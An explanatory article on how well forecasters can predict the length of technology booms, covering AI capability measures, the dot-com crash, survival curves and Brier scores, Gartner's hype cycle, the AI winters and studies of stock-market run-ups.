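# How far forecasters can predict the duration of technology booms and capability growth

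## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast calibrated

A technology boom is a period of years when a new technology attracts attention and money far faster than the rest of the economy grows. Canals, railroads and the internet each had one. Artificial intelligence has been in one since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Economists, investors and AI researchers regularly publish guesses about how long this boom will last.

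Many of these guesses seem to conflict only because they are about different things. An investor who expects the boom to end in 2027 usually means that share prices will fall, while an AI researcher who expects it to run past 2030 usually means that the models will keep getting better. Both could be right, because public excitement, investment and growth in the technology's capabilities can end at different times.

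### Excitement, investment and capability

Excitement is the hardest to define precisely. Researchers count news stories and web searches, survey people about their expectations, or look for mentions of the technology in companies' calls with investors. A long, steep fall in these measures would mark the end of the excitement, though there is no agreed threshold. Counts also mix hope with alarm, since a headline about collapsing AI shares adds as much to a tally of AI news as one about a miracle cure.

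In an investment boom, share prices or physical spending grow far faster than the economy. Anyone can check this, because markets publish prices every day and companies report what they spend on buildings, chips and power equipment every quarter. The boom is also a bubble if prices have gone beyond what future earnings justify and will later reverse, which people can dispute until those earnings are known. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) adds that companies can also build too much. American railroad companies borrowed heavily to lay track in the 19th century, until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Many went bankrupt, and the panic of 1873 followed.

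The financial press has no fixed threshold for how far prices must fall before a boom is over. In early November 2026, MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) used "correction" for a fall of at least 10% in the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies, many of them in technology. Two months earlier, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026) had used the same word for a fall of at least 20%. Anyone who treats a correction as the end of a boom would, on the 10% definition, have declared the AI boom over three times in 2026. Economists studying booms in single industries have used a stricter threshold, counting a fall as a "crash" only if an industry's share prices drop at least 40% within two years.

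Capability growth is measured improvement in what AI systems can do. The best-known measure is the task time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long a skilled human takes to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, however fast the model itself works.

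The end of capability growth would be a trend break, a lasting drop in the rate at which such a measure rises. An apparent break can also come from the measure itself. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set contained too few hard tasks. A plateau in the chart in that range would have been weak evidence of a plateau in the technology. Different measures also give different results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own capability index.

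A boom can end in different ways, depending on which quantity falls short. EconoFact describes one ending in which the technology disappoints, adoption stalls and investment collapses. In another, the technology works and benefits its users, but the companies that built it don't earn enough profit from it to cover what they spent. In a shakeout, individual firms such as Netscape fail while the industry keeps growing. A forecast that "the AI boom will end by 2028" could refer to any of these, and each would have very different consequences for a worker, an investor or a regulator.

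### The internet after 2000

The internet boom of the late 1990s shows that a technology's share prices and its use can move in opposite directions. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index heavy in technology shares, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but internet traffic kept growing. In his August 2002 talk *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that the main US internet links carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 and 40,000 to 70,000 a year later. Traffic had doubled over that year, much as it had in each year since 1997. His 2003 paper *Internet Traffic Growth* still found growth close to that rate.

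At the time, eWeek's *The Internet Puzzle* asked how traffic could keep climbing while dot-coms and network carriers went under. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) explains that the telecom crash came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded the traffic. The crash could therefore happen while demand was still growing, as long as supply grew faster.

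In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko calculated that companies increased the miles of long-distance fiber in the United States fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while better equipment multiplied what each fiber could carry by 100. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose only about fourfold. Internet traffic alone grew about sixteenfold, but it started from a small base compared with telephone calls. Odlyzko concluded that the technology had met the challenge set by the business plans, but that the plans were unrealistic. Technical progress helped end the investment boom, because every improvement in the equipment reduced the number of fibers anyone needed.

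A forecaster who predicted in 1999 that internet traffic would double every year would have been right, but could still have lost most of the money they had invested in technology shares. Many investors believed in much faster growth, and they had some reason to. Odlyzko estimates that traffic rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, about ninetyfold in two years. Growth then slowed to a doubling each year.

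The telecom crash alone cannot establish how AI will go. The fiber was already in the ground when the money ran out, so traffic could keep growing for years. AI developers need new computing capacity to continue at their present pace, so a crash could slow capability growth in a way that the telecom crash did not slow traffic.

In early December 2026 AI shares were falling while measured capability was still rising. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297 and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 7.8%. OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% short of its internal target for the quarter. The deeper worry, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and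 other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), was whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centers. The Nasdaq-100 ended November at 27,065, down from an October peak of 31,361 but still up about 7% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Meanwhile, METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported fast capability gains that are becoming harder to measure. Growth remains exponential on some tasks and is weaker where the work calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Another METR study that month, summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI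 in 2027* (2026), estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### A duration as a curve

A duration forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a boom ends. This is more useful than a single year, which is what people usually ask for. Forecasters usually draw the distribution as a survival curve, which shows the probability that the boom is still going at each future date.

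The curve follows from the hazard rate, the chance that the boom ends in the next period given that it has lasted until now. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the probability of surviving n years is

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

One forecaster might put the hazard at 20% every year. Another, who thinks booms grow more fragile as they age, might start at 10% and add ten percentage points each year.

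| After year | Still going, hazard always 20% | Still going, hazard 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 41% | 30% |
| 5 | 33% | 15% |

Asked for a single number, both forecasters would say "about three years", since that is where each curve crosses 50%. But their probabilities that the boom will last more than five years differ by a factor of two. If the boom gets through its first two years, the forecaster with the constant hazard will still expect about three more, while the one with the rising hazard will expect fewer than two.

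With a constant hazard, a calibrated duration forecast can also be very wide. If the boom has a 20% risk of ending each year, spread evenly through the year, there is a 10% chance that it ends within six months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than ten years. Nobody knows the hazard exactly, but even a forecaster who did would have to give a range this wide.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

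*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as calibrated if the events to which it assigns a probability p occur with relative frequency p. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is therefore a property of a record of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that it is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Readers can therefore see that a long-range forecast is sharp on the day it is published, but may have to wait ten years to find out whether forecasts like it are calibrated.

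A simulation in their paper shows that calibration alone is not enough to make a forecast good. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the first number and stated the second curve exactly. A "climatological" forecaster, named after the practice of forecasting tomorrow's weather from the long-run climate, ignored the first number and stated the same wide curve every round. The test of calibration was what share of each forecast distribution lay below the outcome. A calibrated forecaster's shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the rounds, and both forecasters' shares did. But the climatological forecaster's 80% range was about 3.6 units wide, compared with about 2.6 for the ideal forecaster. Two other forecasters, with errors deliberately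 built into their forecasts, had shares that looked just as evenly spread. The paper recommends seeking the sharpest forecasts, meaning the narrowest, that are still calibrated.

A common way to reward both at once, for events that either happen or do not, is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the Nasdaq-100 will fall next year and a 20% chance that OpenAI's revenue will fall. The Nasdaq-100 falls, but OpenAI's revenue does not. The squared errors are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

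Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature "proper".

Suppose 200 industries are in the middle of a boom, and 40 of them crash within the year. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, the frequency of crashes in past cases, gives each industry a 20% chance of crashing. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.16. A better-informed forecaster gives 35% to 100 of the industries and 5% to the other 100, and 35 of the first group and 5 of the second crash. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but their score is 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the second forecaster's probabilities, so the whole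 improvement comes from distinguishing the industries more likely to crash from those less likely to.

The base-rate forecaster is still useful. An insurer covering all 200 industries would need little else, and many confident pundits would score worse than 0.16. But an investor in a single boom would get the same 20% forecast every year, including the year before the crash.

### Levels, directions and ending dates

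Forecasts about a boom also differ in the kind of question they answer, and some predict a level at a fixed date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a forecast that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made on 14 January 2026 of the longest task time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. This format is good because the date for checking the forecast is known in advance and the percentiles show how unsure she was. But long time horizons were hard to measure. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra already thought her forecast too low. Her median was also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR would soon call its own measurements unreliable.

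Questions about direction, such as whether the Nasdaq-100 will be higher or lower a year from now, are easier. They resolve cleanly and suit the Brier score, but their answers carry little information about duration. For example, a forecast that internet traffic would rise was correct in 2000 and in every year after.

The public most wants forecasts of when a boom will end, but these are the hardest to score. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the advisory firm Capital Economics had a "best guess" that the AI bubble would begin to burst in 2027. The forecast has no probability attached, and it is unclear what would count as beginning to burst. If AI shares fall 25% in 2027 and recover in 2028, the firm and its critics could disagree about whether it was right. The firm's companion forecast, that the S&P 500 would fall at least 20% during 2027, is much easier to check.

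A precise threshold helps, but the end of a boom can be identified only afterwards. For example, we can use the Nasdaq-100 as a rough stand-in for the AI industry and apply the 40% definition of a crash. If the index drops below about 18,800 by October 2028, historians will date the end of the share-price boom to October 2026. If it recovers and sets new records, the October 2026 decline will have been temporary. Nobody could therefore know in December 2026 whether the boom had already ended. Similarly, it takes several new models to distinguish a trend break in capability from a temporary slowdown.

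Forecasts that run past the present also can't be fully scored yet. A boom that survives 2027 refutes a forecaster who was certain it would end that year, but it barely counts against one who gave it a 20% chance of ending each year. One solution is to turn the survival curve into questions with fixed dates, such as whether the crash will have come by the end of year one, year two or year three. The forecaster with the constant 20% hazard answers 20%, 36% and 49%, and the one with the rising hazard answers 10%, 28% and 50%. If the crash comes in the third year, their Brier scores are about 0.14 and 0.11 (lower is better), so the rising-hazard forecast does better. If it comes in the first year, the scores are about 0.44 and 0.53, and the constant-hazard forecast does better. Each forecaster gets three scores, but all three depend on the date of one crash, so they provide much less evidence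 about who understands booms better than three separate tests would.

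## The hype cycle as a forecasting model

The best-known model of how excitement about a technology rises and falls is the hype cycle, a chart from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology purchases. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first one in 1995, and clients liked it enough that the firm now issues new ones every year. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of the chart, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. Fosdick had no data behind his curve. He wanted to help readers tell which technologies would flourish and which would fail, but Fenn's curve always ends with the technology recovering and succeeding.

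### From a curve to a date

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, divide the hype cycle into five phases. The "technology trigger" begins with a breakthrough or public demonstration, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist. Media coverage then carries the technology up to the "peak of inflated expectations", although almost nobody has adopted it yet. Early products run into problems, the press turns negative, suppliers merge or fail, and the technology slides into the "trough of disillusionment". Better products bring it up the "slope of enlightenment". It reaches the "plateau of productivity", the start of mainstream use, when about 30% of its intended users have adopted it.

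Gartner's analysts decide together where each technology belongs on the curve. Early on they rely mainly on the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Gartner analyst Mark Raskino says the evidence includes stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries.

Analysts can't turn a technology's position on the curve into a date unless they also know how fast it is moving. Linden and Fenn describe three speeds. "Fast-track" technologies such as instant messaging get through the cycle in two to four years, "normal" ones in five to eight, and "long-fuse" ones such as email in ten to twenty. Signs of a long fuse include a need for new infrastructure, unsettled regulation, and public fascination that far exceeds what the technology can do. Newer charts use a coloured dot to show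 each technology's expected time to the plateau, from less than two years to more than ten, according to WTOP's *What Is the Gartner Hype Cycle?* (2023). A technology with a "5 to 10 years" dot on a 2026 chart should therefore reach mainstream use between 2031 and 2036.

This duration forecast is incomplete. The dot comes without a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it without inventing a probability. A forecast of "more than 10 years" can only be wrong if the technology arrives within 10 years.

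Gartner's general figures for the length of a cycle also vary a lot. *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) gives three to five years as common, while Raskino put the range at 10 to 30 years. Generative AI took off in November 2022, so it would reach the plateau between late 2025 and late 2027 by the first figure, or between 2032 and 2052 by the second.

The hype cycle combines a curve of expectations, which rises and falls, with an S-shaped curve of the technology's maturity, which climbs slowly at first. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) points out that the tempo of booms and busts depends on how the two interact, and that researchers have only sketched this relationship. Forecasters would need to understand it better to predict dates from the chart.

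### How often technologies follow the curve

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested the charts against counts of news articles and web searches for three of these technologies: tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the firm to base it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate each technology's position on the curve. Three technologies are far too few to estimate how often the pattern fails, so the study is mainly evidence against Gartner's method. Dedehayir and Steinert again found inconsistencies when they reviewed the research on the model in 2016.

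Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts, so he wrote one covering a much longer record. He introduced it in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, had mixed results. Object-oriented programming became ubiquitous, "emergent computing" disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready, took decades longer to mature.

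*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a summary published by Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, says that the predictions held up "not that well". Few technologies went through a recognisable hype cycle, and Gartner failed to identify most of the important ones early. Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve. He thinks people believe in it because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember past predictions as more accurate than they were. His review depends on his own judgement of what counts as following the curve, but it covers failures as well as famous successes.

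In August 2024, The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others become widely used without those swings in sentiment. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough of disillusionment never recover.

These two estimates fit together if about half of all technologies fall into the trough. Out of 100 technologies, 50 would fall in, and 20 of those would recover. The shares depend on how one defines excitement and adoption. Even if the share completing the cycle were twice as high, it would still be a minority, whereas Linden and Fenn expected "most technologies" to "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment.

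The Economist estimates that 60% of technologies that enter the trough never reach the plateau. Because fewer than half reach it, there is no median time to the plateau for technologies in the trough. A dot marked "5 to 10 years" can describe only the 40% that recover. If it were right for four out of five of those, 32% of the technologies in the trough would reach the plateau on schedule.

Gartner has a label for technologies it expects to fail, "obsolete before plateau", which Gerard found in the firm's 2018 guide. Analysts could fix the problem by using this label, but they would have to apply it to most of the technologies in the trough and choose the right ones.

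### Why the chart is hard to refute

The vertical axis has no units. Linden and Fenn labelled it "visibility" in 2003, and Gartner now says it measures expectations. Each technology also has its own scale, so a niche product at its peak may get less attention than a famous one in its trough. Linden and Fenn attribute the curve's first rise mainly to the media and its second mainly to better performance and growing adoption. A reader therefore can't check whether a technology has fallen by half since its peak, or say what that would mean.

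A technology's placement on the curve is hard to check for a similar reason. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center described the chart as "not specifically based on data", though widely accepted among technologists. The same technology can also appear in different places on different charts. In 2003, Linden and Fenn thought speech recognition might be on the slope in call centers but still in the trough on desktop computers. The distinction is sensible, but it allows several answers to where speech recognition was.

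The plateau's threshold of 30% adoption is harder to test than it looks, because it refers to the technology's intended users, and Linden and Fenn allow this group to grow or shrink as the technology finds its market. A product that fails with the general public could still reach the plateau if its intended users narrow to radiologists.

Many technologies also disappear from the charts, some from one year to the next, before anyone can check on them. Gartner profiles about 2,000 technologies and related frameworks each year and chooses a few for its emerging technologies chart, which had 25 in 2024. Others arrive late, such as Gerard's example of the smartphone, which appeared on the slope in 2006 without having been at the peak. CMSWire's *Gartner Names 7 Hype Cycle Technologies* notes that leaving the chart doesn't mean a technology has been replaced or set aside, so a missing technology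 could have succeeded or failed.

If Gartner's analysts drop failures from the chart sooner than successes, the technologies that remain will make the curve look more reliable than it is. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that are still visible. A fair test would follow every technology on one year's chart for twenty years, including those Gartner stopped mentioning.

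Linden and Fenn also list special cases. Fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through the cycle repeatedly, "ghosts" stay in the trough for years, and "extinct" ones never reach the plateau. Each category describes something real, but a model that allows for all of them is compatible with almost any history, and analysts can choose the category after seeing what happened.

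Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can produce the whole curve, including the recovery, when expectations rise a second time. If they are right, even a perfect fit to the curve wouldn't show that a technology had matured.

### A communication aid for buyers

The best defence of the chart is that it was always meant more to educate than to predict dates. Linden and Fenn call it an "educational tool" that helps companies understand why enthusiasm runs ahead of results. They find it most useful for explaining why a company's technology planners disagree with the newspapers. At the peak, the planners can advise waiting while other companies learn the hard lessons, unless the technology is strategically important. In the trough, they can suggest another look, because solid products may be emerging unnoticed.

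This is reasonable advice, and a buyer can follow it without knowing how long any phase will last. It only assumes that publicity is a poor guide to usefulness. Linden and Fenn even recommend other methods, such as scorecards that rate opportunities against each other, for deciding which technologies to put first.

But accepting this defence means giving up most of the claim that the chart can predict. If the chart's purpose is to teach buyers to distrust publicity, it does not need dots with years on them. Gartner still includes them, and still advertises the method as a view of "how a technology or application will evolve over time". It can fairly defend the chart as a teaching aid, but it needs a record of accurate forecasts to justify the years.

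Gartner's recent placements of AI illustrate the difference. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) put generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, past the peak of inflated expectations. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it was in the trough a year later, with many corporate projects stalling and only 43% of organisations saying their data was ready for AI. Chi-gyu Hwang of Digital Today reported that in 2026 Gartner assessed 30 technologies for its generative AI chart and placed none on the plateau.

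These placements may well have described frustrated corporate buyers accurately. But an investor who read the August 2024 chart as a signal to sell would have been early. The Nasdaq-100 reached its 2026 high 26 months later, in October 2026, and METR was still measuring fast capability gains that November. Gartner (2026) itself wrote in October that AI investment remained strong and that some technologies on its AI chart were "accelerating faster than expected".

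### The two AI winters

AI has been through the hype cycle before, and Gartner's categories were little help in predicting the timing. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed AI both as a long-fuse technology, which might take one or two decades to get through the cycle, and as a phoenix, which keeps returning to the start and so may never reach the plateau.

Researchers call the two collapses in funding for artificial intelligence "AI winters". The first boom began in 1956 with a workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. In 1963 the US military's research agency, now called DARPA, began making large grants. Progress fell short of the researchers' promises, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing report for Britain's research council. Britain then withdrew most of its support, and DARPA sharply cut its funding in 1974.

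AI funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to configure customers' orders. Japan launched a ten-year national project in 1982, and DARPA started a large program in 1983. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and DARPA soon cut its funding again. By 2003, Linden and Fenn counted expert systems among the technologies that had shrunk to niche uses.

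The dates are less certain than they look because they depend on how a boom is defined. The first boom began in 1963 if a boom requires substantial funding, and the second ended in 1992 if it lasted as long as Japan's project.

| | Usual dates | Length | Alternative dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First boom | 1956–1974 | 18 years | 1963–1974 | 11 years |
| Second boom | 1980–1987 | 7 years | 1980–1992 | 12 years |

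The slumps are not regular either. The first lasted about six years. Some people think the second was over by the mid-1990s, while others date its end to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

One way to forecast the length of the third boom is to use the lengths of the first two as a range. If all three booms come from the same process, this method works only one time in three, because before any of them has happened, the third is equally likely to be the shortest, the middle one or the longest. On the usual dates, the method gives a range of 7 to 18 years, so the third boom would end between 2029 and 2040.

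A forecaster can get a wider and more honest range by assuming that every boom has the same constant hazard rate. Two endings in 25 years of boom suggest a hazard of about 8% a year. If that were exactly right, there would be an 80% chance that the third boom lasts between 1.3 and 29 years. But two endings are very weak evidence about the hazard. Allowing for this, the probability that the third boom lasts longer than x years is

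P(longer than x) = (25 / (25 + x))²

where 25 is the total length of the past booms and the exponent is the number of them. The 80% range is now 1.4 to 54 years. For a boom that began in November 2022, that means an end between 2024 and 2076, and the boom has already outlasted the start of this range.

The alternative dates don't help much. If the hazard is constant, the 80% range is still 1.2 to 50 years, and it is a coincidence that the two booms lasted 11 and 12 years. A pundit could mistake the similar lengths for a regularity and predict a crash around 2034.

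Finding another past case would help only a little. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* raises the possibility in its subtitle that work on those two technologies was a "forgotten wave" of AI. If it was, and it lasted ten years, adding it to the usual two cases would narrow the range to between 1.3 and 40 years.

Even these ranges assume that the third boom resembles the earlier ones, but its funding is very different. Government agencies paid for much of the earlier work, so a few officials could cause a winter by cancelling grants. Private companies pay for most of the current boom, and how long they can keep spending depends heavily on their investors.

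## Predicting when a stock-market boom will end

Investors show how much they expect of a technology by the prices they pay for shares in its companies. Economists have nearly a century of detailed data on US share prices, but they still disagree about whether anyone can predict when a boom will end. The best-known skeptic is Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for his research on asset prices.

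Fama accepts that prices sometimes soar and then collapse. But he defines a bubble as an irrational rise that implies a predictable strong fall, so a rise followed by a collapse that nobody could have foreseen doesn't count. "You have to be able to predict that there is some end to it," he said in 2016, and he thought no statistical test had predicted such an end. A fair test has to include booms that kept going even though they looked as extreme at the time as those that collapsed.

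### What followed 40 industry booms

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) searched US share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 were followed by a crash of at least 40% within two years. The other 19 included health-care shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years.

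Fama was right about average returns. After a run-up, an industry's shares gained 7% on average over the next year and nothing over two years, which roughly matched the market's two-year return. But that average combines the industries that crashed, which lost 42% over two years, with the others, which gained 46%.

The size of the run-up is a good predictor of the risk of a crash. The last column of this table converts each two-year probability into a monthly hazard, assuming the hazard is constant.

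| Run-up over two years, above the market | Cases | Share followed by a crash | Monthly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | all months | 14% | 0.6% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 0.9% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 1.8% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 3.1% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 5.8% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 6.5% |

In the 100% row, the chance of avoiding a crash for 24 months is 47%. If the monthly hazard h is constant, then (1 − h)²⁴ = 0.47, which gives h ≈ 3.1%. That is about five times the normal risk, which matters to pension fund managers, but it doesn't single out any month as the likely start of a crash. A forecaster who predicted every month that a crash was about to begin would be wrong about 97% of the time.

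The actual peaks were bunched somewhat toward the start. Nine of the 21 came within three months of the signal (the month in which the run-up first reached 100%), six came after five to nine months, and six after 11 to 17 months. This is partly because a fall counted only if it reached 40% before the two years were over, which left later peaks less time to qualify. Even so, apart from the month of the signal itself, no month contained the peaks of more than three of the 40 run-ups.

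On average, the price rose another 30% after the signal and took six months to peak. Selling short (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) is therefore a dangerous way to bet against a boom. Computer hardware shares gave the signal in March 1999 and rose another 113% before peaking 17 months later, when an investor who had shorted $100 of them would have been down $113. Two years after the signal, the shares were 32% below their price at the signal, so the bet would have paid off for anyone who could afford to keep it open.

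Greenwood and colleagues found it "virtually impossible" to beat the market over one year by selling after a run-up. Over two years or more, investors could beat it if they also looked at other warning signs.

### Warning signs and a small sample

The run-ups that crashed differed from the others in several ways. Share prices had become more volatile over the previous year. Shares in younger companies had risen faster than those in older ones. About 34% of companies had issued a substantial amount of new stock in the past year, compared with 22% where no crash followed. The market was also more expensive relative to its past earnings. The rise had accelerated too, with 123 percentage points of it coming in the second year, compared with 91 in the run-ups that did not crash.

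Neither heavy trading nor sales growth helped distinguish the two groups, since sales were growing quickly in both. At least on the US evidence, real revenue behind a boom is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

These signs come from testing 11 characteristics on only 40 cases, so a few would look useful by luck. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this in several ways. Six characteristics passed a lenient correction, and acceleration held up best under the strictest one. The researchers also looked at 107 run-ups in 31 other countries and found that 53 of the run-ups crashed. Bigger run-ups were again more likely to crash, though the chance after a 150% run-up was 67%, compared with 80% in the original 40 cases.

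The larger problem is that the cases are not independent. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities are counted separately in 1928 and 1929, although they crashed together. Five more of the 21 crashes come from 1999 and 2000. Grouped by date, the 40 run-ups come from about 16 separate periods. The 95% confidence interval around the 53% figure would run from about 37% to 68% with 40 independent cases, but from roughly 30% to 75% with 16. Many of the foreign cases come from the same dot-com and commodity booms, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

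The evidence therefore meets part of Fama's challenge. A forecaster can identify industries that are much more likely than usual to crash within two years, but can't say in which month and has only a rough idea of the odds.

### The warnings of 1996

Some experts warned about the dot-com boom, but more than three years before it ended. On 3 December 1996 the economist Robert Shiller told the Federal Reserve's board that share prices were too high. Two days later its chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed up asset values too far. The S&P 500 stood at about 744 at the time and peaked at 1,527 in March 2000.

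Fama uses this episode against Shiller. *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), an early draft of Greenwood, Shleifer and You's run-up study, points out that US share prices at their low in 2003 were still higher than when Shiller gave the warning. Technology shares, however, fell below their level at the time of the warning. The Nasdaq Composite was at about 1,300 in December 1996, nearly quadrupled, and then fell to 1,114 in October 2002. An investor who sold technology shares because of the warning would have ended up slightly ahead, but only after watching them rise for more than three years.

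Under the two-year limit in the run-up study, someone who identifies a bubble in 1996 gets no credit when prices crash in 2000. This is a sensible rule for judging forecasts of timing, but it also counts against someone who understood the overvaluation perfectly.

### Why informed traders do not set the date

*Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2003 paper by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, explains why a bubble can continue even when enough professional traders recognise it that their combined selling would end it.

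In their model, a share price first rises for good reasons, such as a new technology that raises expected profits. At some point the price passes what those profits justify, but enthusiastic investors keep buying and it continues to rise at the same rate. Informed traders notice the overpricing one after another over, say, 12 months. None knows how many noticed earlier, so a trader who has just spotted the bubble might be among the first or the last.

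The enthusiasts have enough money to absorb sales by a few informed traders. The price collapses only when a critical share of them, say half, have sold. A trader who sells alone therefore gives up further gains without ending the bubble. Staying in for another month is worthwhile as long as

(chance of a crash this month) × (share of the price lost in a crash) < (extra return from staying in this month).

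If shares are beating safe investments by 2% a month and a crash would cut their price by 40%, a trader should stay invested until the monthly chance of a crash reaches 5%. That chance is only 3.1% after a 100% run-up, so the trader would stay invested despite knowing that a crash within two years was more likely than not.

Every informed trader makes the same calculation, so each waits for some time after noticing the bubble before selling. If half of them have noticed by month six and all of them wait ten months, half have sold by month 16. The price then collapses, ten months after enough traders knew about the bubble to end it. The other half don't sell in time, although they followed the same rule.

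An outsider can't work out the date of the crash either, because it depends on when the overpricing began, which nobody can observe, and on how long traders wait to sell, which depends on their guesses about each other. Even unimportant news can trigger the crash by giving traders a common moment to sell. If too few sell then, the others may become more confident and the bubble can last longer.

The model assumes that no trader is rich enough to burst the bubble alone, which is realistic for large markets. The model also fits what happened in the dot-com boom. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds held large amounts of technology stock while prices were rising and cut their holdings of many of those shares before those shares fell.

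### Tests for explosive growth

Other economists look for bubbles in the shape of the price curve. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu designed the most widely used test, which many central banks now apply to the markets they watch. It starts from a simple equation:

(change in price this month) = a + b × (price last month) + noise.

If b is zero, the price follows a random walk, and its level doesn't help predict the next change. If b is above zero, a higher price leads to a bigger increase, and growth is explosive. The test estimates b over many stretches of the data and compares the strongest evidence of explosive growth with the strongest that random walks produce by chance. An explosive episode begins when the test statistic rises above a critical value and ends when it falls back below.

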